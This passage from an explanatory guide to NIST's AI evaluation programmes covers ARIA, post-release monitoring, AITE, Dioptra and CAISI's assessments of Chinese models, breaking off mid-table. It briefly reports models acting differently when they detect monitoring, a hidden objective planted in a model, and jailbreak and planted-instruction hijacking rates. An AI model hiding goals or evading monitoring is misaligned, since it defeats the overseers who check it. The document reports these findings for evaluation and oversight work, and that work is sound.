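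The results of a well-run study may also not apply elsewhere. Trainees may gain more from AI than experienced staff do, and how people do in an hour's exercise may not predict how they do over a year of work. Volunteers imitating criminals may give up sooner than criminals would. The results also go out of date quickly, since the developer may replace the model before the researchers finish their analysis, and people get better at using AI with practice.

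Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who described difficulties at every stage of such studies. Emerging solutions include test systems with recorded versions and shared libraries of standard tasks. Both would make it easier to repeat a study on a newer model, although the cost of recruiting people would remain.

### ARIA: one task tested in three ways

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) is broader than an uplift study. It examines how an application behaves, how it responds to attack and what happens when ordinary people use it. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing:

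- Model testing uses prepared prompts to check whether the application can do what its maker claims.
- In red-teaming, people try to make it break its rules.
- In field testing, people use it for an everyday purpose and then answer a questionnaire.

In the pilot, ARIA 0.1, five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots. NIST used three scenarios, each standing in for a more serious risk.

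| Scenario | What the application should do | The risk it represents |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Revealing private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet and preferences | Failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel information | Stating falsehoods confidently |

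The substitutes are safe and easy for anyone to understand. But an application that does not reveal the end of a TV series might still explain how to make a poison, and the pilot could not show how closely the two kinds of withholding are related.

An application could break its rules by releasing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information. Counting both as violations is a good design choice, because a chatbot that refused every request would otherwise get a perfect score.

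The model tests were short, with three prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. The Meal Planner prompts varied a request for a 4 July barbecue. One was for food suitable for someone with a nut allergy, another was for someone with coeliac disease, and a third was for burgers "the more raw, the better".

#### What the pilot found

Seven annotators made 1,582 judgments about 508 conversations, according to NIST (2025). When asked whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell in another 111 cases. In a smaller set of calibrated judgments, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times. Calibration usually means getting annotators to apply a question in the same way. Yes made up 29 percent of the definite answers in the first set and 18 percent in the second. These percentages are not failure rates for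 normal use, because testers were trying to cause failures in some of the conversations.

NIST combined the annotators' judgments and the testers' questionnaires into a Contextual Robustness Index, on which 0 is the lowest risk and 10 the highest. It published three examples:

| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
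| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each has a different application and task. Each application's overall score equals its worst score across the three levels. This is cautious but can mislead, because Application C's 6.30 comes entirely from eight prepared prompts, and the application did much better with ordinary users.

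Application B's results are the best argument for testing with people. Its field testers gave it the best possible score for not revealing spoilers and a fairly good one for accuracy, but rated it exactly in the middle of the scale for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. It seems to have avoided spoilers without being very useful, a weakness that is much less clear in its model test score.

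These scores should be treated with some caution. NIST chose which questions would count towards the index after testing, though it plans to do this at the design stage in future. It is also still working out how to include uncertainty in the scores. The field tests only approximated real use because NIST gave people a task, in what it calls "pseudo-real world conditions". The pilot also had no control group, so it could not show whether people would have planned better trips with another tool, such as a map.

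#### Where the programme stands

ARIA is not a certification scheme, so a company that took part cannot claim that NIST approved its product. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reported that later rounds would let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. NIST also said it might study wider effects, such as those on workers, if it had the resources.

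NIST does not appear to have begun a second round. In June 2026, its *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page was still about the pilot. The pilot report (AI 700-2) includes the questionnaires, prompts and instructions for testers, so an organisation can adapt them for its own field test without waiting for NIST.

### AI 800-4: monitoring after release

Even a good field test can miss problems that arise later, as the system, its users and the world change. For example, the charity's assistant may start giving wrong answers when rental law changes.

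*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes why such changes are hard to catch. The report, NIST AI 800-4, is final, but it surveys problems and does not set out a monitoring procedure. It covers any measurement of an AI system after the system goes into at least partial use, and concentrates on generative AI.

CAISI staff first drafted categories from 23 papers that described real cases of monitoring or improved the methods for it. In April and May 2025 they held two workshops with outside experts and federal agencies, followed by a larger one with NIST's AI consortium. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten agencies. The team followed citations and participants' suggestions until it had 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into categories and types of problem.

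This is a good way to find out what practitioners worry about, but not how common or serious each problem is, because neither the participants nor the papers were a random sample.

The table lists the six categories, each with a question the charity might ask and one of the obstacles Rao and colleagues found.

| Category | The charity's question | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the answers still correct? | Verified answers to compare them with may come late, cost too much or not exist |
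| Operational | Is the assistant available when staff need it? | Records are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Do caseworkers still check the drafts? | Usage records don't reveal what people intended |
| Security | Is anyone planting instructions in tenants' messages? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does our use of tenants' data follow the law? | Rules change and differ from place to place |
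| Large-scale impacts | Do more tenants keep their homes? | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. That seems plausible, because security flaws are easier than human factors to study without access to a company's users.

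#### Obstacles that affect every category

The most basic obstacle is the lack of trusted guidelines on what to measure or which tools to use. Each incident database has its own criteria, and participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what reaches the news. Some also did not know what to do after finding an anomaly, a question that falls partly under NIST's guidance on incidents.

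Developers and customers each see only part of the system, as in testing before release. In one exercise, teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had given a model, and the team without access to the training data did not find it. Employers also don't see what their staff do with AI on personal accounts.

Sharing records would help, but they may contain private information that a company cannot legally pass on. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying how people use its models, illustrates the trade-off between protecting privacy and seeing detail. A weekly count of the charity's eviction questions would not identify anyone, but it also would not show that the assistant gave one family the wrong deadline.

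Companies also have little incentive to look for problems. Monitoring costs money that customers may not want to pay, and publicly reporting an incident can harm the company. Qualified staff are hard to find. One participant said that an organisation can take months to approve a study of people, even one exempt from the usual research rules. Developers may have to accept higher running costs or slightly less capable models to keep AI agents easy to monitor.

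Using a model to review conversations reduces the cost but, like automatic grading, adds errors. Surveys are cheap, but participants expected most users to ignore them and dissatisfied users to reply more often. If 5 percent of satisfied users and 40 percent of dissatisfied ones respond, a service that satisfies 90 percent of its users will appear to satisfy only 53 percent. The charity would do better to have a senior caseworker check a random sample of answers each week.

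### Choosing a method

ExecutiveGov reports that organisations increasingly use benchmarks to decide what to buy, especially when they are short of time or money. This is reasonable if the question is about the model alone. The costs and times below are rough, and a large or dangerous project could exceed them.

| Method | Cost | Time to a result | What it can show | What it usually can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
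| Benchmark | Low once the questions exist | Hours or days | How well a model does tasks that software can grade | Whether people do better with it |
| Uplift study | High | Weeks or months | Whether the system improves people's results on the chosen tasks | Effects on other tasks or after long use |
| Field test | Medium to high | Weeks | How people use the system and where it fails them | How they would have done without it |
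| Monitoring | Modest at first, but it continues | Days for a breakdown, months for a trend | Rare failures, unexpected uses and changes over time | What caused a change |

The charity should start with the benchmark, because recruiting 180 trainees to test a model that gets most answers wrong would be a waste. A field test with a dozen caseworkers would then reveal practical problems, such as drafts that take longer to correct than caseworkers would need to write them from scratch. The charity needs a full uplift study only if the result could change its decision and it can afford enough participants. It should monitor the assistant for as long as staff use it.

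For a model that might help someone make a weapon, an uplift study matters more than monitoring, which may detect misuse only after the harm is done. If the developer releases the model's weights, it won't be able to monitor most uses.

The charity can also combine the last two methods. If it can only afford the assistant for half of its offices in the first year, it could choose those offices by lottery and compare the advice given in the two halves. With few offices the result would be uncertain, but the charity would be paying for the assistant and checking the advice anyway.

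## Having a model tested by NIST and reading the result

NIST does not certify AI products and tests only some kinds of model, so the housing charity has to test its assistant itself. Developers and buyers can still get measurements or tools from NIST in several ways.

| Who you are | Route | What you get | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer whose model suits one of NIST's tasks | AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) | A score on data you have never seen | Your organisation, model and scores |
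| Owner of unpublished data | AITE, as a data provider | Scores for leading models on your own task | The scores, not the data |
| Anyone who can program in Python | Dioptra, free software | A way to run and repeat your own tests | Whatever you publish |
| Developer of an advanced model | Voluntary agreement with CAISSI | Government tests, often before release | Often nothing |
| Federal agency choosing an AI tool | USAi, the government's shared AI platform | Testing methods developed with CAISSI | Depends on the agency |
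| Buyer considering a Chinese model | CAISI's published assessments | A comparison with American models | The whole assessment |

The most advanced models can also go through the voluntary process under Executive Order 14409, but the White House finalised the testing framework in August 2026 without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

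### AITE: tests on withheld data

NIST launched AITE in July 2026 and scheduled testing to begin in August. NIST withholds the test data from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. Anyone who accepts the rules and the participation agreement may submit a model that works with NIST's software interface. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.

People can also submit data. The charity could offer its 200 unpublished questions and learn how leading models handle tenants' problems without running the tests itself. NIST (2026) eventually wants hundreds of tests, but it is accepting very few new ones in the first of four phases, and chooses them by how easy they are to add and how much difference they are likely to make.

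In the first three tests, a model receives images and text and answers in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes each as a test of a basic ability in its field, and NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve.

| Test | The wider problem | Test cases | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Tuning tiny devices that trap single electrons, which experts now do largely by trial and error | 641 | Mean squared error |
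| Genome variant curation | Checking reported differences between a person's DNA and a reference genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety event recognition | Spotting emergencies in more imagery than people can watch | 3,000 | Detection cost |

Mean squared error weights large mistakes heavily. A model that is off by 1 on nine answers and by 10 on the tenth scores 10.9. A model that is off by 3 on all ten scores 9 and ranks higher, although its typical answer is worse.

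A detection cost combines missed events and false alarms. In its usual form, it is

(cost of a miss × share of events × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × share of non-events × false-alarm rate).

Suppose 1 percent of images show an emergency. One model misses 10 percent of emergencies and raises false alarms on 5 percent of other images. A second misses 30 percent of emergencies but raises false alarms on only 1 percent of other images. If a miss counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, the first model ranks higher, with an average weighted error of 0.10 per image against 0.16. If a miss counts only five times as much, the second ranks higher, with 0.02 against 0.05. A fire service should therefore check the weights in the test plan before it relies on the ranking.

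For every submitted system, NIST publishes the scores, their uncertainty and the name of the submitting organisation, so a developer can't hide its entry and publicise the result only if it is good. NIST also promises a summary report at least once a year. It protects the submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a government category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

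At launch, NIST had results for only one example model, so the leaderboard could not yet help anyone choose between products. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks, and against presenting a result as NIST's endorsement. Even though NIST withholds the test data, a developer that could submit many versions might use the scores to gradually tune its model to the test.

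NIST's older contests work in a similar way. In its face recognition tests, developers send in software and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have not seen. In the Text Retrieval Conference, which began in 1992, research teams search the same collection of documents and assessors judge what they find. AITE is closer to the face recognition tests, because the model is sent to where the data is held.

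### Dioptra: running your own tests

Dioptra is open-source software for running experiments on AI models and recording what happened. It was an early "alpha" version from 2022, and NIST released the first full version in July 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. Developers can use it while building a model, buyers before purchasing one, and auditors afterwards.

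Suppose the maker of Blightspot, the invented model that recognises tomato diseases, wants to know how dark a photo can be before the model starts to miss blight.

| Component | What it is | Blightspot's version |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Python code for one step | Load photos, darken them, run the model, or count correct answers |
| Plugin | A package of functions | All four functions |
| Entrypoint | A workflow that sets the order of the steps | Load, darken, run, count |
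| Experiment | A container for related runs | "Dim light" |
| Job | One run with particular settings | Darken every photo by 40 percent |
| Queue | The jobs waiting for one kind of worker | Ten jobs, one for each level of darkness |
| Worker | The computing environment that runs a job | A container with the software Blightspot needs |
| Artifact | A saved output | The darkened photos and the scores |

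The company writes the functions, registers them in a plugin, puts them in order in an entrypoint and attaches the entrypoint to an experiment. It then starts the jobs from a web page or a Python program. Dioptra queues each job, a worker runs it, and Dioptra stores the results. It also saves snapshots of the code and settings, so a colleague can repeat the "40 percent" run months later and check that nothing else changed.

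NIST's *Dioptra* says the current release is 1.1.0 and development is continuing. *Genomics Cybersecurity*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (the NCCoE), also lists Dioptra among the centre's projects, with a draft in preparation. Dioptra's documentation has tutorials, and outsiders can contribute code.

Dioptra is "primarily a platform for executing custom code", according to NIST's *Workflow Architecture*, and that code has to be in Python. The company must still decide what to test, find suitable photos and write the steps. Dioptra can record that detection fell to 74 percent, but it can't determine whether that is good enough or make a bad test valid.

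Users have to log in, but NIST lists controls on what each user may do as "coming soon". Until those controls are available, an organisation with confidential models should give each team its own installation or limit a shared one to people who may see everything on it.

### Agreements with CAISI

The AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026.

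By that date, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

A company gets expert testing and a chance to fix problems before launch, but the announcement contains no promise to publish results. So a customer who hears "CAISI tested our model" should ask which version it tested, for what, and what it found. The number 40 doesn't answer these questions, because it is a count of evaluations, not passes.

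CAISSI also works with outside evaluators. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for the chemistry risks of AI models and the first result of Scale's partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

#### Government purchases

CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) dates from 18 March 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal work settings. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the two agencies also plan guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. Agencies will still judge products against their own needs, so a supplier cannot ask CAISI for a general approval that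 every department must accept.

#### Testing without sharing secrets

Testing a company's model on a hospital's patient records is awkward because either the hospital has to send the company its records or the company has to hand over its model. CAISI signed a research agreement on this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit, on 27 March 2026. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying them, according to ExecutiveGov.

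*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes OpenMined's earlier trial of the approach on a commercial model. The work with CAISI is still research, and hospitals cannot yet order it as a service. If it succeeds, it could also make private benchmarks easier to trust, because an outsider could check some properties of the questions without obtaining them.

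### The published assessments

CAISI's best-known public results come from three assessments of Chinese models. All the models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

| | DeepSeek, September 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai |
| American models compared | OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss; Anthropic's Opus 4 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini; Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | Mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview |
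| Tests | 19 benchmarks, including security and censorship | 9 capability benchmarks | 9 capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards |
| Capability | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | About eight months behind the American frontier | Similar to GPT-5.2, a model about six months older |
| Cost | GPT-5 mini 35 percent cheaper on average | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks | Not compared |

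CAISI also assessed two models from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI: Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and, with the UK's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3 in July 2026. As of 5 December 2026, NIST had listed no newer assessment, and there were reports that publication had been halted.

#### Scores and their errors

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an error for nearly every score. The table shows six of the nine benchmarks, in percent.

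| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 ± 0.9 | Not given | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated from part of the test) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
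| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported software faults | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer expert science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve advanced school maths problems | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 |

These are standard errors, but CAISI's charts of overall capability use 95 percent intervals, so the two are easy to confuse. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by 2 points on PortBench, but the standard error of that difference is about 7, so the test does not show which model is better. The maths scores are all so close to 100 that they hardly distinguish the models.

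The results also depend on the test settings. CAISI turned off the American companies' outer layer of safeguards, such as filters, for the capability tests, so a customer using the public version of GPT-5.5 may not get help with the attacks behind its 40.7 percent score. CAISI also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for maths. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on the maths tests.

Comparisons between models are safest within one assessment. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in early July, but NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists 24 percent, and NIST does not explain the change.

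In the Kimi K3 assessment, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. This proves that it can do so, at least on a network with no active defenders, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 2 to 40 percent.

#### What "eight months behind" means

CAISI uses a statistical model like the basic one in NIST's AI 800-3 to combine benchmark results into a capability score. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) scores DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260.

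GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76 percent.

The lag is the age of the American model that performs about as well, not a forecast of how long DeepSeek will need to catch up. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro matched American models that were only about two months old.

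The detailed scores fit poorly with the statistical model's assumption that the same tasks are hard for every AI model. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests and one of the two science tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on hacking puzzles, PortBench and abstract reasoning.

The fall in the lag from eight months in May to six in July also doesn't show that Chinese developers were catching up, because the two assessments didn't cover the same subjects. In May, CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, including abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. The July assessment had no abstract reasoning test, and leaving out a weak subject could shorten the measured lag without any improvement in the models.

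#### Security and safeguards

NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents based on it were also 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to obey planted instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The first result is easier to use because it includes both rates, whereas "12 times" could mean 60 percent against 5 percent or 1.2 percent against 0.1 percent.

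GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks across email, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used software to devise attacks specifically for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

Its safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused any of the ten tasks that asked for working attacks without giving a reason. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the scores do not show whether the answers would have helped anyone.

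These tests covered only prompts, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so a good score is weak evidence that a determined criminal couldn't misuse the model. The score is more useful to a company that plans to run the model itself and wants to know how it will respond to ordinary users and hostile emails.

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so its results may not apply to the developers' online services, which can have extra filters. The results also do not show what those services do with customers' data.

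Censorship tests need similar care because the results can depend on the language of the questions. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent when asked in English.

#### Cost

In 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models". It based this on one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. That model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. A different American model won the capability comparison, so a buyer could not get both the top scores and that saving.

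CAISI explained its choice more fully in 2026. It ruled out American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

The result varies so much partly because the developers' prices differ. DeepSeek charged more for new input, but less for output and much less for input that the model had already processed.

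| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Summarising a long document, with 200,000 tokens of new input and 5,000 of output, would cost 37 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 17 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent that repeatedly rereads its notes might use 20,000 tokens of new input, a million of repeated input and 20,000 of output, which would cost 12 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 18 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. In practice, the models would also use different numbers of tokens for the same job.

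CAISI averaged the cost over tasks that both models solved. This is a fair comparison for successes, but it leaves out what customers spend on failures, which can be substantial for a model that fails half the time. CAISI also used the developers' list prices, but a company that runs DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own computers will have different costs.

The GLM-5.2 assessment has no cost comparison. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* cites an estimate by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that GLM-5.2 offers coding and agent abilities similar to those of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. CAISI's PortBench scores cast doubt on the claim that the models' abilities are similar.

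### Objections to the assessments

Winsome Marketing, a marketing company's blog, objected that CAISI had chosen the benchmarks, their weights and the American models for the 2025 assessment, and that these choices shape the conclusions. Any comparison depends on such choices, but they are more of a concern if CAISI could have made them after seeing the results. In 2026 CAISI said that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. That is a good answer for the overall score, but not for every chart. One chart in the DeepSeek V4 Pro assessment shows only those of CAISI's benchmarks on which the model trailed, so readers are better off using the full table.

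The choice of comparison models is harder to defend in the safeguard tests. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on and GLM-5.2 without any added filters. It explains that people would use each model this way in practice if they ran GLM-5.2 themselves. The comparison is useful to a buyer choosing between these options, but it does not show which company trained its model to behave more safely.

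Outsiders cannot check PortBench because CAISI keeps it private to avoid contamination, though CAISI had promised a fuller description. GLM-5.2 scored 34 points lower on PortBench than on the public SWE-Bench Verified, and Opus 4.8 scored 26 points lower. Much of GLM-5.2's drop may therefore come from PortBench being harder, rather than from Z.ai tuning its model to public tests.

CAISI's broader conclusion does not depend on the private test. GLM-5.2 also trailed GPT-5.5 on two public tests, by 19 points on ExploitBench and by 31 on the hacking puzzles. CAISI reproduced some of the developer's own results to check that it had set the model up properly.

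The objection to national framing applies most strongly to the 2025 announcement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the assessment showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, so the results are not evidence about French or Canadian models. The American models in the comparison included none from Google or xAI.

CAISI studies Chinese models because the White House directed it to in the AI Action Plan. Its later assessments are more measured: CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American rival, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country. An office that only wanted to promote American products would have had little reason to publish either finding. But all five of these assessments concern Chinese models, and buyers have no comparable CAISI report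 on the weaknesses of an American one, though the centre has tested many.

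## Judging NIST's independence from political direction

The White House's instruction to study Chinese models is not improper in itself. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, the President appoints its director, and no law makes its AI work independent of the elected government. Someone who relies on a NIST result mainly needs to know whether officials could have altered it or withheld another result that would change how it is interpreted.

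Five questions help to separate ordinary direction from interference with findings.

| Question | Ordinary direction | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the topics? | Elected officials choose what NIST studies and say so in public | They rule out a topic because they expect an unwelcome answer |
| Who words the conclusions? | Scientists write the report, and officials comment under their own names | Officials rewrite or delete what the data showed |
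| Who may stop publication? | A stated rule keeps dangerous details back, whoever made the model | Officials decide case by case after seeing the results |
| Who can be dismissed? | The President replaces people in policy posts | Staff lose their jobs over a result, or expect to |
| Who pays? | Congress funds the work whatever it finds | A funder or a tested company can punish a bad result |

Outsiders can usually see who chose a topic at NIST and who lost a job, but they rarely see deleted sentences or unpublished reports. A lack of evidence of political interference is therefore less reassuring when the question is whether text was cut or a report was withheld.

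### Early complaints about the AI Safety Institute

The first accusations of undue influence came under President Biden and concerned private groups. In December 2023, leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee complained that NIST planned to fund outside research on AI safety with little public notice or competition. Politico named the RAND Corporation as an intended partner. RAND had received large grants from a funder linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe.

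In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher with ties to the same movement, because they feared for the Institute's objectivity. The Commerce Department made him the Institute's head of AI safety the next month.

Both complaints were about money and hiring. Nobody pointed to a finding the Institute had distorted, and it had not yet published any findings. Critics could still fairly say that a small group with strong views had a lot of influence over the Institute's choice of topics, although Biden's order had included dangerous capabilities among them.

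### 2025: staff, agreements and the risk framework

Elizabeth Kelly, the Institute's first director, left in February 2025. In March NIST dismissed about 70 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. Earlier press reports had put the planned number as high as 500. The dismissals left fewer people to produce results, but they are poor evidence that anyone was punishing NIST for a result, because the administration was making similar cuts across the government.

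The same month, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the research agreement for members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium. The new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from members. It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and asked members to give priority to reducing "ideological bias".

This was a change of topics, and members remained free to study fairness elsewhere. The reported wording did not tell them what to find, which would have been interference. The new topic carries a risk, because "ideological bias" can be measured only after somebody defines it. An official who chooses the definition after seeing how each model answers can make almost any model look biased.

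The AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further by telling NIST to delete three subjects from its AI Risk Management Framework: misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. One clear target is Govern 3, a part of the framework that asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity and inclusion when they manage AI risks. NIST covers false information and energy use more fully in the framework's generative AI companion, AI 600-1, which the plan does not name. NIST had not published the revised framework by March 2026.

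An elected government may change the advice in the framework, but some of what NIST says about bias concerns measurement. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified women and 10 percent of qualified men, the gap exists however the framework describes it. Removing a recommendation about diversity would be a policy choice, but discouraging evaluators from reporting the gap would hide a finding. Readers can check which of these NIST has done in the new edition.

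There is little public information about whether political direction has affected the wording of NIST's conclusions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a much broader lesson from the 2025 DeepSeek assessment than its data supported, but he did so under his own name. References to marginalised groups were removed from Lane's paper on evaluating standards between 2024 and 2026, and nobody has said publicly who made that decision. There is no public evidence that an official changed a score.

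The administration also asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million for fiscal year 2026, complaining that the agency had funded awards for "curricula that advance a radical climate agenda", as MeriTalk reported. A House subcommittee instead proposed an increase of nearly $123 million.

### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns was CAISI's director for four days in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). He had worked at Anthropic since December 2024. The Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk's summary, that the White House had him removed once it realised he had worked there. The Commerce Department gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), saying that Burns was still going through the hiring process when it chose somebody else.

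A director who has just left a company that the centre tests has a conflict of interest. The usual remedy is to keep that person out of decisions about the old employer. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court at the time, over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If the Post is right, the centre's staff had some reason to think that a result favourable to Anthropic would be unwelcome. This could have affected the centre's findings, but no one has shown that it did.

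Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and came from the non-profit MITRE. He resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In the April statement that MeriTalk printed, the department praised his "scientific leadership" but did not call the appointment temporary. Neither Fall nor the department has linked his departure to a test result.

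NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head of the centre since then. The Senate confirmed Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, as director on 18 May by 46 votes to 43, according to AIP's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*. He was sworn in on 30 June, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director for the centre within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

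One advantage of Raman's double role is that the Senate has examined him. But the President can dismiss him as easily as he could dismiss a separate director, and running all of NIST leaves Raman less time to defend one small office.

### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The order had just given the NSA the leading role in cyber testing. The Journal's unnamed sources said one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's report.

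A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the order. Nobody has published the order's text, so its exact scope is unknown.

The centre has published several things since the reported order:

| Date (2026) | Publication | Kind |
|---|---|---|
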